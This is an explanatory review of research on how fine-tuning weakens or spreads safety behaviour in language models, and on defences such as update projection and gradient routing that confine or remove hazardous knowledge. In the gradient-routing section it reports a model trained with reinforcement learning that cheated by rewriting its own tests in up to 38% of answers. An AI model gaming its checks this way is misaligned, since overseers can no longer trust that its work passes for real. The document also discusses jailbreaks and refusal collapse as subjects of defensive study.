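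This supports the idea that fine-tuning changes a model most where new prompts resemble the training prompts. But similar shifts in activations don't necessarily make answers equally harmful. In a separate analysis, activations before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. Zhang and colleagues fitted that relation to scores from the fine-tuned models, so a developer would need a comparable, already fine-tuned model to predict scores this way.

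Gradients would be more useful if they could identify harmful examples before training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers from a misaligned model. A random insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a random secure one did 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. Both models had already been fine-tuned on insecure code when the gradients were computed.

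In the same models before fine-tuning, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. The clear signal in Mistral therefore appeared only after fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues' method can help investigate a misaligned model, but it would not have given the developers advance warning. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that the framing of the data made only a small difference to the first step. Reddy and colleagues compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of each network, so full gradients might do better. The results also don't always carry over between models. When the fine-tuned Qwen model processed harmful answers from Mistral, the figure fell to 24.7%, well below chance.

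### Why good training might spread less

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape the character of its model, Claude, often change Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that a little good data may not improve a model's character as broadly as narrow fine-tuning can damage it in emergent misalignment.

Askin and colleagues took models that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned and trained them further on good answers for a single topic and task. In most cases, misalignment fell to nearly zero on a broad set of questions, regardless of which data had caused it. But these models had been aligned shortly before the narrow fine-tuning, so the good data may have restored a disposition that was still mostly present, and giving a model a new disposition could be harder.

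Li and colleagues argue that the effects of fine-tuning depend on how closely new prompts resemble the training data. If so, the effects of both good and bad training could spread widely in some cases and hardly at all in others. Their experiments covered only harmful data and a few kinds of harmless advice and code, not character training. A direct test on character training would use the original model to predict which contexts the training data will affect, then compare the prediction with the trained model's behaviour.

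## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned the open language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of harmful requests it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, because unrelated training should not move the weights along those directions.

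### Why unrelated training should miss

Suppose a model has n weights and its refusals depend on d directions. A random direction spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all n dimensions, so the share that falls in the d directions is about

d/n

With a billion weights and 100 directions, this fraction is one ten-millionth. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a small random update would do correspondingly little damage on average.

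But Nadaf's gradient measurements showed that even the first step of fine-tuning on harmless chat data pushes a model towards misaligned answers far more than a random step would. Another explanation, from Springer and colleagues, is that training can reach the sensitive directions later even if its first step avoids them.

### The Fisher information matrix

Their theory measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how much small weight changes alter a model's answers. Take a model with one weight θ that refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for refusing and −p for complying. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, weighted by how often the model gives each answer:

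p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the same small change in θ has less effect on a model that almost always refuses.

With many weights, each slope becomes a gradient v, and the average of vvᵀ is a matrix F. A small weight change Δ alters the model's distribution of answers by about

½ΔᵀFΔ

as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. F is the Hessian of this divergence, so its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the answers change most. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the span of the top d eigenvectors, with F computed on examples of the behaviour to be preserved. They assume that the model already behaves ideally on these examples, so any change counts as damage.

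### How curvature bends the path

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start of training, and let H be that loss's Hessian. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to almost nothing.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The part of g inside the sensitive subspace is no longer than a small number ε.
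- **Curvature coupling.** The part of Hg inside the sensitive subspace, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

Under gradient flow, the weights start with velocity −g and acceleration Hg. After a short time t they have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Hg

Inside the sensitive subspace, the first term is tiny because the gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to that subspace, but curvature coupling makes the second term grow like t². If damage is proportional to the square of this movement, the damage grows like t⁴, which Springer and colleagues call a quartic law.

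For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its refusals depend only on y. Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is

−x − cxy

The slopes are −1 − cy for x and −cx for y, so the first gradient is (−1, 0). With c = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves x to 0.1 and leaves y at 0. The slope for y is then −0.02, so the second step moves y to 0.002. Under gradient flow, y is approximately ½ct², which is 0.10 at t = 1 and 0.40 at t = 2, so damage proportional to y² grows about sixteenfold between those times. If c were zero, the line y = 0 would be invariant and fine-tuning would never affect refusals.

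### What the theorem shows

Springer and colleagues prove that, if the conditions hold, the weighted movement in the sensitive subspace is at least

½γt² − εt

for a short time, apart from an error of order t³. This guarantees nothing before t = 2ε/γ, and nothing about the end of a long run.

This result also does not prove the quartic law, because the formula ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out terms of order |Δ|³. The total movement |Δ| is proportional to t, so these terms can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

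The two-weight example shows why this matters if refusals depend on y − 0.1x² instead of y. At the starting point 0.1x² has no slope, so F is the same and all three conditions still hold. At t = 1, x is about 1.007 and y is about 0.100, so y − 0.1x² is about −0.001. The weights have drifted as predicted, but refusals have hardly changed because the sensitive direction turned as the weights moved. The quartic law therefore needs another assumption to rule out this kind of cancellation.

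The paper's broader claim is that fragility is "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent on curved manifolds". The theorem doesn't establish this because it doesn't show that real models and datasets meet its conditions. Damage also doesn't always keep growing during fine-tuning. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks with LoRA. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then less common. Both models with 8 billion weights ended close to their starting rates of harmful answers.

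Some of the measured damage may not be real. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge labelled many of these replies unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge misclassified a loss of ability as a loss of safety.

### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, with LoRA and by training all the weights. A judge model scored their responses to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

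| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Harmful medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Reckless financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
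| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on maths problems weakened Qwen's safety training a lot but Llama's only a little. With LoRA, Llama's score after training on maths or summaries was no higher than before, so harmless fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety.

To explain these differences, they calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each model's total weight change. When all the weights were trained, the score was clearly higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for harmless data. But it did not identify one subset of general instructions that did serious damage, and with LoRA it was not clearly related to harmfulness.

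The overlap score can only be computed from the finished weights, so it can't serve as a forecast. It also rises with the size of the weight change, whatever its direction. More importantly, it doesn't show how the weights entered the sensitive subspace. A high score is equally consistent with the first step having moved them directly into it, and then curvature would not be needed to explain the damage.

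Nobody has measured the curvature coupling in these models. Springer and colleagues say that second-order analysis takes too much computation, which is true of computing a language model's full Hessian, but the condition needs only the product Hg. A developer can estimate Hg from two gradients, one at the start and one after a tiny step. In the two-weight example, the gradient changes from (−1, 0) to (−1, −0.02) after a step of 0.1, so the coupling is detectable before y has moved. Combined with an estimate of F, the same calculation could give an early warning for a real model.

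The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is better. Springer and colleagues found that F's eigenvalues fell steeply, but they estimated F from only 100 safe responses. If each response contributes one gradient, at most 100 eigenvalues can be non-zero. Guo and colleagues also used 100 examples, but they compared refusals with science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions.

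Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages the last stage of processing, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. In the last layer, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for science questions. However, the rise could be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. They used gradients only for refusals, for which the squared slope in the one-weight model is (1 − p)². This rises a hundredfold when p falls from 0.99 to 0.9. Weaker refusals still wouldn't explain why the rise was concentrated in the last layers.

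The ease of repair is stronger evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. After the 100-example fine-tune, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0%. In one version of the model, starting each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%.

Guo and colleagues also chose training examples whose gradients looked least likely to interfere with safety. Unsafe answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Avoiding conflict at the start was not enough to preserve safety, as Springer and colleagues would predict. But the selected examples could still have overlapped somewhat with the sensitive directions at the start, so the result doesn't show that curvature was responsible.

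LoRA helped at first. It left unsafe answers at 2.4% after 100 examples, but they reached 44.8% after 5,000.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for weight directions that affect safety without affecting usefulness. They subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest singular directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on useful or harmful data and tested the effect of keeping only the part of the update along those directions.

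These directions captured similar shares of the harmful and useful updates, whereas directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful one. Updates along them were also unusually effective at increasing both maths accuracy and harmfulness. In one test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on a mixture of maths and harmful examples. Keeping the top half of the directions preserved about a third of the gain in accuracy and two fifths of the rise in harmfulness. The pattern was similar across five models, and the researchers found no clean separation in the models' internal activity either.

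These tests covered dominant directions, so they could have missed a weak one that is specific to safety, and they don't rule out Nadaf's persona subspaces. How a developer trains safety could matter too. According to *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), safety training with LoRA changes weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the model's existing main ones. The similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with over 0.4 when all the weights were trained.

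The Alignment Instability Condition does not require the sensitive directions to affect only safety. But if useful tasks also rely on those directions, their initial gradients probably won't be orthogonal to them. Fine-tuning on those tasks could then damage safety immediately, even without curvature.

*The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to expect such overlap. For each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, where a is the activity entering the matrix and δ is the gradient with respect to its output. Training can therefore change the matrix only along directions present in its inputs. In OLMo-2-1B, the inputs to the attention layers were concentrated in a few directions, with 50 of the 2,048 holding 30–42% of the total squared activity. Harmless and harmful text probably share many of these directions, since both are ordinary language.

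In a comparison of 14 safety-trained or instruction-trained models with their base models, changes to the query and key matrices, which read from the residual stream, were 2.1 times as concentrated in the 50 main input directions as expected by chance. This tilt is modest, since twice the chance level is only 2.4% of the squared change in a model with 4,096 dimensions. The same tilt appeared late in pretraining and in several other kinds of further training, so it is not specific to safety training.

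A developer also can't protect safety simply by freezing the matrices that read from the residual stream. When Ruscio and Thompson restricted LoRA to the matrices that write to the residual stream, it achieved 98% of the improvement it achieved with all the matrices. With only the query and key matrices, it achieved 83%.

### Projecting updates away from protected directions

One defence is to remove the part of each update that lies in the sensitive subspace. In the original two-weight example, this would hold y at 0 and preserve refusals completely. Curvature can't undo this protection if the removal happens at every step.

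But a fixed projection fails if the sensitive direction changes during training. In the version where refusals depend on y − 0.1x², holding y at 0 would still let x grow, and the expression would reach −0.1 at t = 1. Without the projection, it would reach only −0.001, so the projection would make the damage worse.

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by protecting outputs. It runs harmful prompts through the original model and records the activity entering each layer. It then allows only weight changes that don't affect the layer's output for those inputs. For example, if harmful prompts always produce multiples of (1, 1), adding (0.3, −0.3) to a neuron's incoming weights doesn't change its weighted sum for those prompts, but raises it by 0.3 for the input (1, 0).

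If every layer meets this condition exactly, the model's outputs on the recorded prompts cannot change, however long or curved the training path is. The first layer gives the same output as before, so the second receives the same input, and so on through the remaining layers. The guarantee is only approximate when the prompts use every input direction at least slightly, and it doesn't cover harmful prompts that produce different activity from the recorded ones.

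Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of new harmful prompts before fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. Afterwards, the rate was 8.8% with ordinary LoRA and 2.8% with GuardSpace. Maths accuracy was also higher with GuardSpace, at 26.0% compared with 24.6%. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the unsafe answer rate was 56.0% with LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. Removing the projection from GuardSpace raised its rate to 52.0%, so the projection provided most of the protection. About 220 prompts were enough to build a good projection, but 120 were not.

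Springer and colleagues argue that such projections give only temporary protection. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, however, the rate of unsafe answers stayed near its minimum for all eight passes through the data. Without the projection, the rate exceeded 20% after six or seven passes.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, WSR-Tune. It rewrites each weight matrix in coordinates based on the model's activity during refusals, then freezes the 10% of coefficients to which refusals are most sensitive. For Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on maths, the average success rate of direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals) fell from 20.8% to 6.9%. Maths accuracy fell from 41.2% to 39.0%.

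Most of the improvement came from freezing. Applying the same procedure in the original coordinates already cut the success rate to 9.2%, with an accuracy of 40.4%. The benefit also varied between models, and in Gemma-2-9B the rate fell only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

Kim and colleagues did not compare WSR-Tune with GuardSpace, but both papers tested AsFT, a method that penalises updates in directions thought to be harmful. With harmless maths data, AsFT lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in the GuardSpace experiments and by 21.5 in the WSR-Tune experiments. The accuracy lost by protecting safety can therefore depend heavily on the training set-up as well as the method.

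## Confining a capability by masking gradients

GuardSpace and similar methods restrict training to protect behaviour that a model already has. A developer can also restrict training to choose where a model stores what it learns. In gradient routing, the developer labels some training examples, such as all texts about virology, and lets them change only a small set of chosen weights. Deleting those weights after training should remove what the model learned from those examples. Without such a restriction, skills often share neurons, so there may be no separate set of weights to delete.

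### A network with four weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method. In its simplest form, the network computes its output as usual, but on labelled examples a mask sets the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero. Training on these examples therefore stays in the flat region where only the marked weights vary. The mask makes this region invariant for any architecture or data. With Adam, the developer has to skip the whole update for the unmarked weights, because running averages and weight decay can move a weight even when its current gradient is zero.

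As an example, take a model that outputs

(u₁ + v₁)x₁ + (u₂ + v₂)x₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the marked weights and all four weights start at zero. An ordinary example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and it updates only u₁ and u₂. A labelled example has input (1, 1) and target 3, and it updates only v₁ and v₂.

The labelled example always moves v₁ and v₂ equally, and u₂ never moves because x₂ is 0 in the ordinary example. To fit both examples, the model needs u₁ + v₁ = 1 and u₁ + 2v₁ = 3. Training therefore ends with u₁ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 2.

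Deleting v₁ and v₂ changes the output for the labelled example from 3 to −1, so the model has lost that ability. But it also changes the output for the ordinary example from 1 to −1. This damage occurs even though the mask worked perfectly, because v₁ contributed to the output on ordinary examples and u₁ learned to compensate for it.

Switching the marked weights off whenever the model trains on an ordinary example fixes this. Then u₁, v₁ and v₂ all reach 1. After deletion, the model outputs 1 for both inputs, just as it would if it had never trained on the labelled example.

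### Examples without labels

If the labels were complete, a developer could simply leave the labelled examples out of the training data, which is called data filtering. The main argument for gradient routing is therefore based on how it performs when labels are missing.

Suppose u₁ has reached 1, and the example with input (1, 1) arrives without its label, so it updates all four weights. If v₁ and v₂ are still zero, the error is −2, and a step with learning rate 0.1 raises every weight by 0.2. If labelled examples have already raised v₁ and v₂ to 0.9, the error is −0.2, and every weight rises by 0.02. The update to the other two weights is smaller because v₁ and v₂ have already removed most of the error.

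In networks with more than one layer, how far a weight moves also depends on the other weights on its path. In the two-weight network a·w·x, the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If a marked path has both weights at 1 and an unmarked path has both at 0.1, the same error moves the marked weights ten times as far as the unmarked ones.

Cloud and colleagues call this tendency absorption, and they found signs of it in a language model with 303 million weights. They routed the gradients for the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed the gradients for those words.

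Masking doesn't guarantee absorption. An unlabelled example may arrive before the marked weights have learned anything useful, or it may require knowledge that the labelled examples don't teach. The marked weights must also be active while the model processes the example. If they are off, training adjusts the other weights to correct the full error. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which processes each kind of text with a separate module. When some of the unwanted text was unlabelled, deleting DEMix's module for unwanted text improved the model's predictions of that text.

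A developer therefore wants the marked weights on for absorption but off for clean removal. The first large experiment got this balance wrong. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "DNA" and "influenza", to marked neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on a set of virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially damaged ordinary ability more. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its virology knowledge by training on two virology texts. The loss on virology stayed 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

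### Selective masking on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each block of the network, they marked one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden neurons. They divided the data into three groups:

- Articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of all tokens, updated only the marked weights.
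- A random tenth of the other articles trained the model with the marked weights switched off.
- The remaining articles trained the whole model normally.

The second group teaches the model to work without the marked weights, and the third allows absorption. Shilov and colleagues also changed where the mask acts. In the earlier experiments, the mask blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, which distorted the gradients for earlier layers and still let labelled examples change some unmarked weights. The new method, selective gradient masking, computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the unmarked weights to zero.

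The experiment compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to match each method's final loss. A good method has a high value for biology, which means thorough removal, and low values for the other subjects.

| Method | General topics | Related sciences | Biology |
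|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |
| Selective masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the related sciences than the strict filter did. It reduced performance on general topics by 5%, or 6% by another figure in the paper. The filters did better than ordinary training on those topics because the computing power they freed went to training on more general text.

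But masking mostly prevented the main version of the model from learning biology, instead of confining what it learned to the marked weights. Its biology penalty was 85% even with those weights in place. A looser version had more marked neurons and let biology articles update some shared weights. Its penalty was 30% before removal and 88% after, which is closer to a capability that a developer can keep or delete.

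To test whether the knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched an ordinary model on biology. The masked model took 350 steps, the same as the strictly filtered one, and the weakly filtered one took 325. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on an unwanted topic, took only 50. The masked model was also slightly worse on general topics, which might have slowed its relearning. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, the masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first and then followed the same curve, so some of the knowledge had probably been easy to recover.

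The experiments on missing labels trained a smaller model, with 64 million weights, on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After removal, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and just 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled data had leaked. Leakage was between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. By the same measure, a data filter leaks 100% of the Spanish it misses. However, the missing labels were random, and real classifiers may tend to miss unusual texts, which could be harder to absorb.

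Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients without any mask. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the marked weights than in the unmarked weights. But the unmarked weights received gradients of similar size from Spanish and English, so size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. Their directions probably matter too, but nobody has measured them in these models.

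### Several removable topics in one model

The largest test of the idea in pretraining comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The goal was to give different users different capabilities without training a separate model for each. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted topic, alongside a main module that is always on. The restricted topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

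At 800 million weights, GRAM roughly matched five separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of their total training compute. It did so even though half of the batches of restricted-topic text also updated the shared weights. Removal can therefore be useful without exact invariance. When the labels were complete, Roland and colleagues got similar results without gradient routing, by training a model on data that excluded the restricted topics and then adding a LoRA adapter for each one.

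When half of the data had no labels, GRAM limited capability on the restricted topics better than filtering or LoRA did. With its modules removed, it predicted text on those topics only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's modules also worked well together, while LoRA adapters used together generally interfered with one another.

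In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. With both methods, the removed topics became harder to restore with a fixed amount of fine-tuning as the models grew. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion weights and one at 5 billion. They also did not test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which deployed assistants go through.

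### When masking harms general ability

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) got much worse results from masking. The aim was to delete a model's word-for-word memory of repeated texts. The training data contained 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. Within the feed-forward layers, repeated stories could update only the "memorisation" neurons, and the other stories could update only the remaining neurons.

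The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, even with all its neurons in place. Repeated stories also teach grammar and vocabulary, but most of the neurons could not learn from them. Deleting the memorisation neurons made predictions even worse, and this damage grew during training.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second problem to co-adaptation, the effect that drove u₁ to −1 in the four-weight example. They prove that it occurs in a simple linear network. If N steps have passed since the last labelled example and the learning rate is γ, the damage is at least proportional to N(1 − γ)^N. The damage kept growing in the experiment, but the proof doesn't establish that it must, because this lower bound grows for about 1/γ steps and then shrinks.

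These results are mainly evidence against a strict division of the weights. Ghosal and colleagues never trained the masked model with the memorisation neurons switched off, as Shilov and colleagues did for a tenth of their non-biology articles. The unwanted content also differed, since stories drawn from the same source as the rest of the data share nearly all of their useful features with it, while much of the vocabulary of biology, and nearly all of Spanish, is distinct. Masking should therefore harm performance more when the unwanted capability overlaps more with the wanted ones.

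Their alternative leaves gradients unmasked and controls which neurons are active. In the small experiments, all texts shared 70% of the feed-forward neurons, and the rest formed a pool of "sinks". Each text had an identification number that activated the same 30% of the pool whenever the text appeared. The shared neurons learn from every text, so later texts partly overwrite what they memorise about earlier ones. Each sink is active for fewer texts, so what it memorises lasts longer. Once the sinks have memorised a text, the model's error on it is small, so training does less to make the shared neurons memorise it too. The active sinks also differ between texts, which prevents the shared neurons from becoming dependent on particular sinks.

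With the sinks removed, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. A good deal of memory therefore remained in the shared neurons. The method also depends on recognising repeated texts. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had inconsistent identification numbers, but worked much less well at 50%.

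### From topics to behaviour

Topics and repeated texts are relatively easy to label, but in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to confine a behavior, using a method called GRAFT. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earn a high reward. The model had to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value, and return both a solution and a test of it as code. It earned full reward whenever the solution passed the test, so it could cheat by rewriting the test.

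Ward and colleagues froze the original weights, added two adapters, each a small set of new neurons, and marked one of them. When a program flagged an answer as cheating, they updated only the marked adapter, at double strength. For all other answers, they updated both. On separate coding problems that offered no way to cheat, they switched off the marked adapter and trained only the other one, much like the remedy in the four-weight example.

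With both adapters in place, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers. Removing the marked adapter brought cheating close to zero. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points above the base model's. Training the same adapters without routing and then deleting one left a model that still cheated about 22% of the time, so deleting an adapter is not enough on its own.

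Nadaf's filter on weight gradients had failed to prevent misalignment, whereas GRAFT provided one adapter where cheating could form, which reduced the benefit of learning it in the other adapter. But Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak, because in exploratory runs the gradients separated less strongly between adapters than Shilov and colleagues had reported. Removing that first adapter can also delete useful skills, since honest answers train both adapters.

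Some proponents of gradient routing hope to build "selective modularity" into advanced models, with separable parts only for the properties that matter most for safety. This could allow a capable physics assistant that knows nothing about human society or its own situation, or a model with different dispositions for different users. They concede that such structure may reduce performance too much, that it gives cruder control than training on behaviour, and that the properties it can produce may not help. They are also unsure how to distinguish a disposition from a capability. Roland and colleagues add that when a wanted and an unwanted capability overlap substantially, separating them cleanly may be impossible with any method.

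### Moving knowledge that a model already has

Most developers would rather modify an existing model than repeat its pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this, called REX, for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

REX adds eight experts to each layer. They start as copies of the experts that the model uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and REX weakens the originals. Hazardous text then updates only the new experts. General text updates only the old ones, and the new ones are switched off while the model processes it. Both kinds of text also train the router, which learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.

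Before REX, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered 83.2% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing would give 25%. Removing the new experts after training left the score at 62.9%, so much of the knowledge was still in the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to those weights, which lowered the score to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they contained most of what the model needed to answer. Without the experts, the model scored 77.2% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 82.4% for the original, and most of the loss was in biology and health.

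Masking gradients was not enough to move the knowledge. A mask stops new knowledge from entering the old experts but doesn't erase the knowledge already in them. Another model, Intern-S2, originally scored 83.4%. After the experts were removed, it scored 68.4% with masking alone and 64.3% with the full method before RMU.

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of general instructions, without the life-science material:

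| Version | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, which were then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after removing the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The new experts appear to absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. This helps a developer who fine-tunes the full model and then removes the experts before release. People who download the public version don't have those experts, so the 63.0% figure is a better guide to what their fine-tuning might restore.
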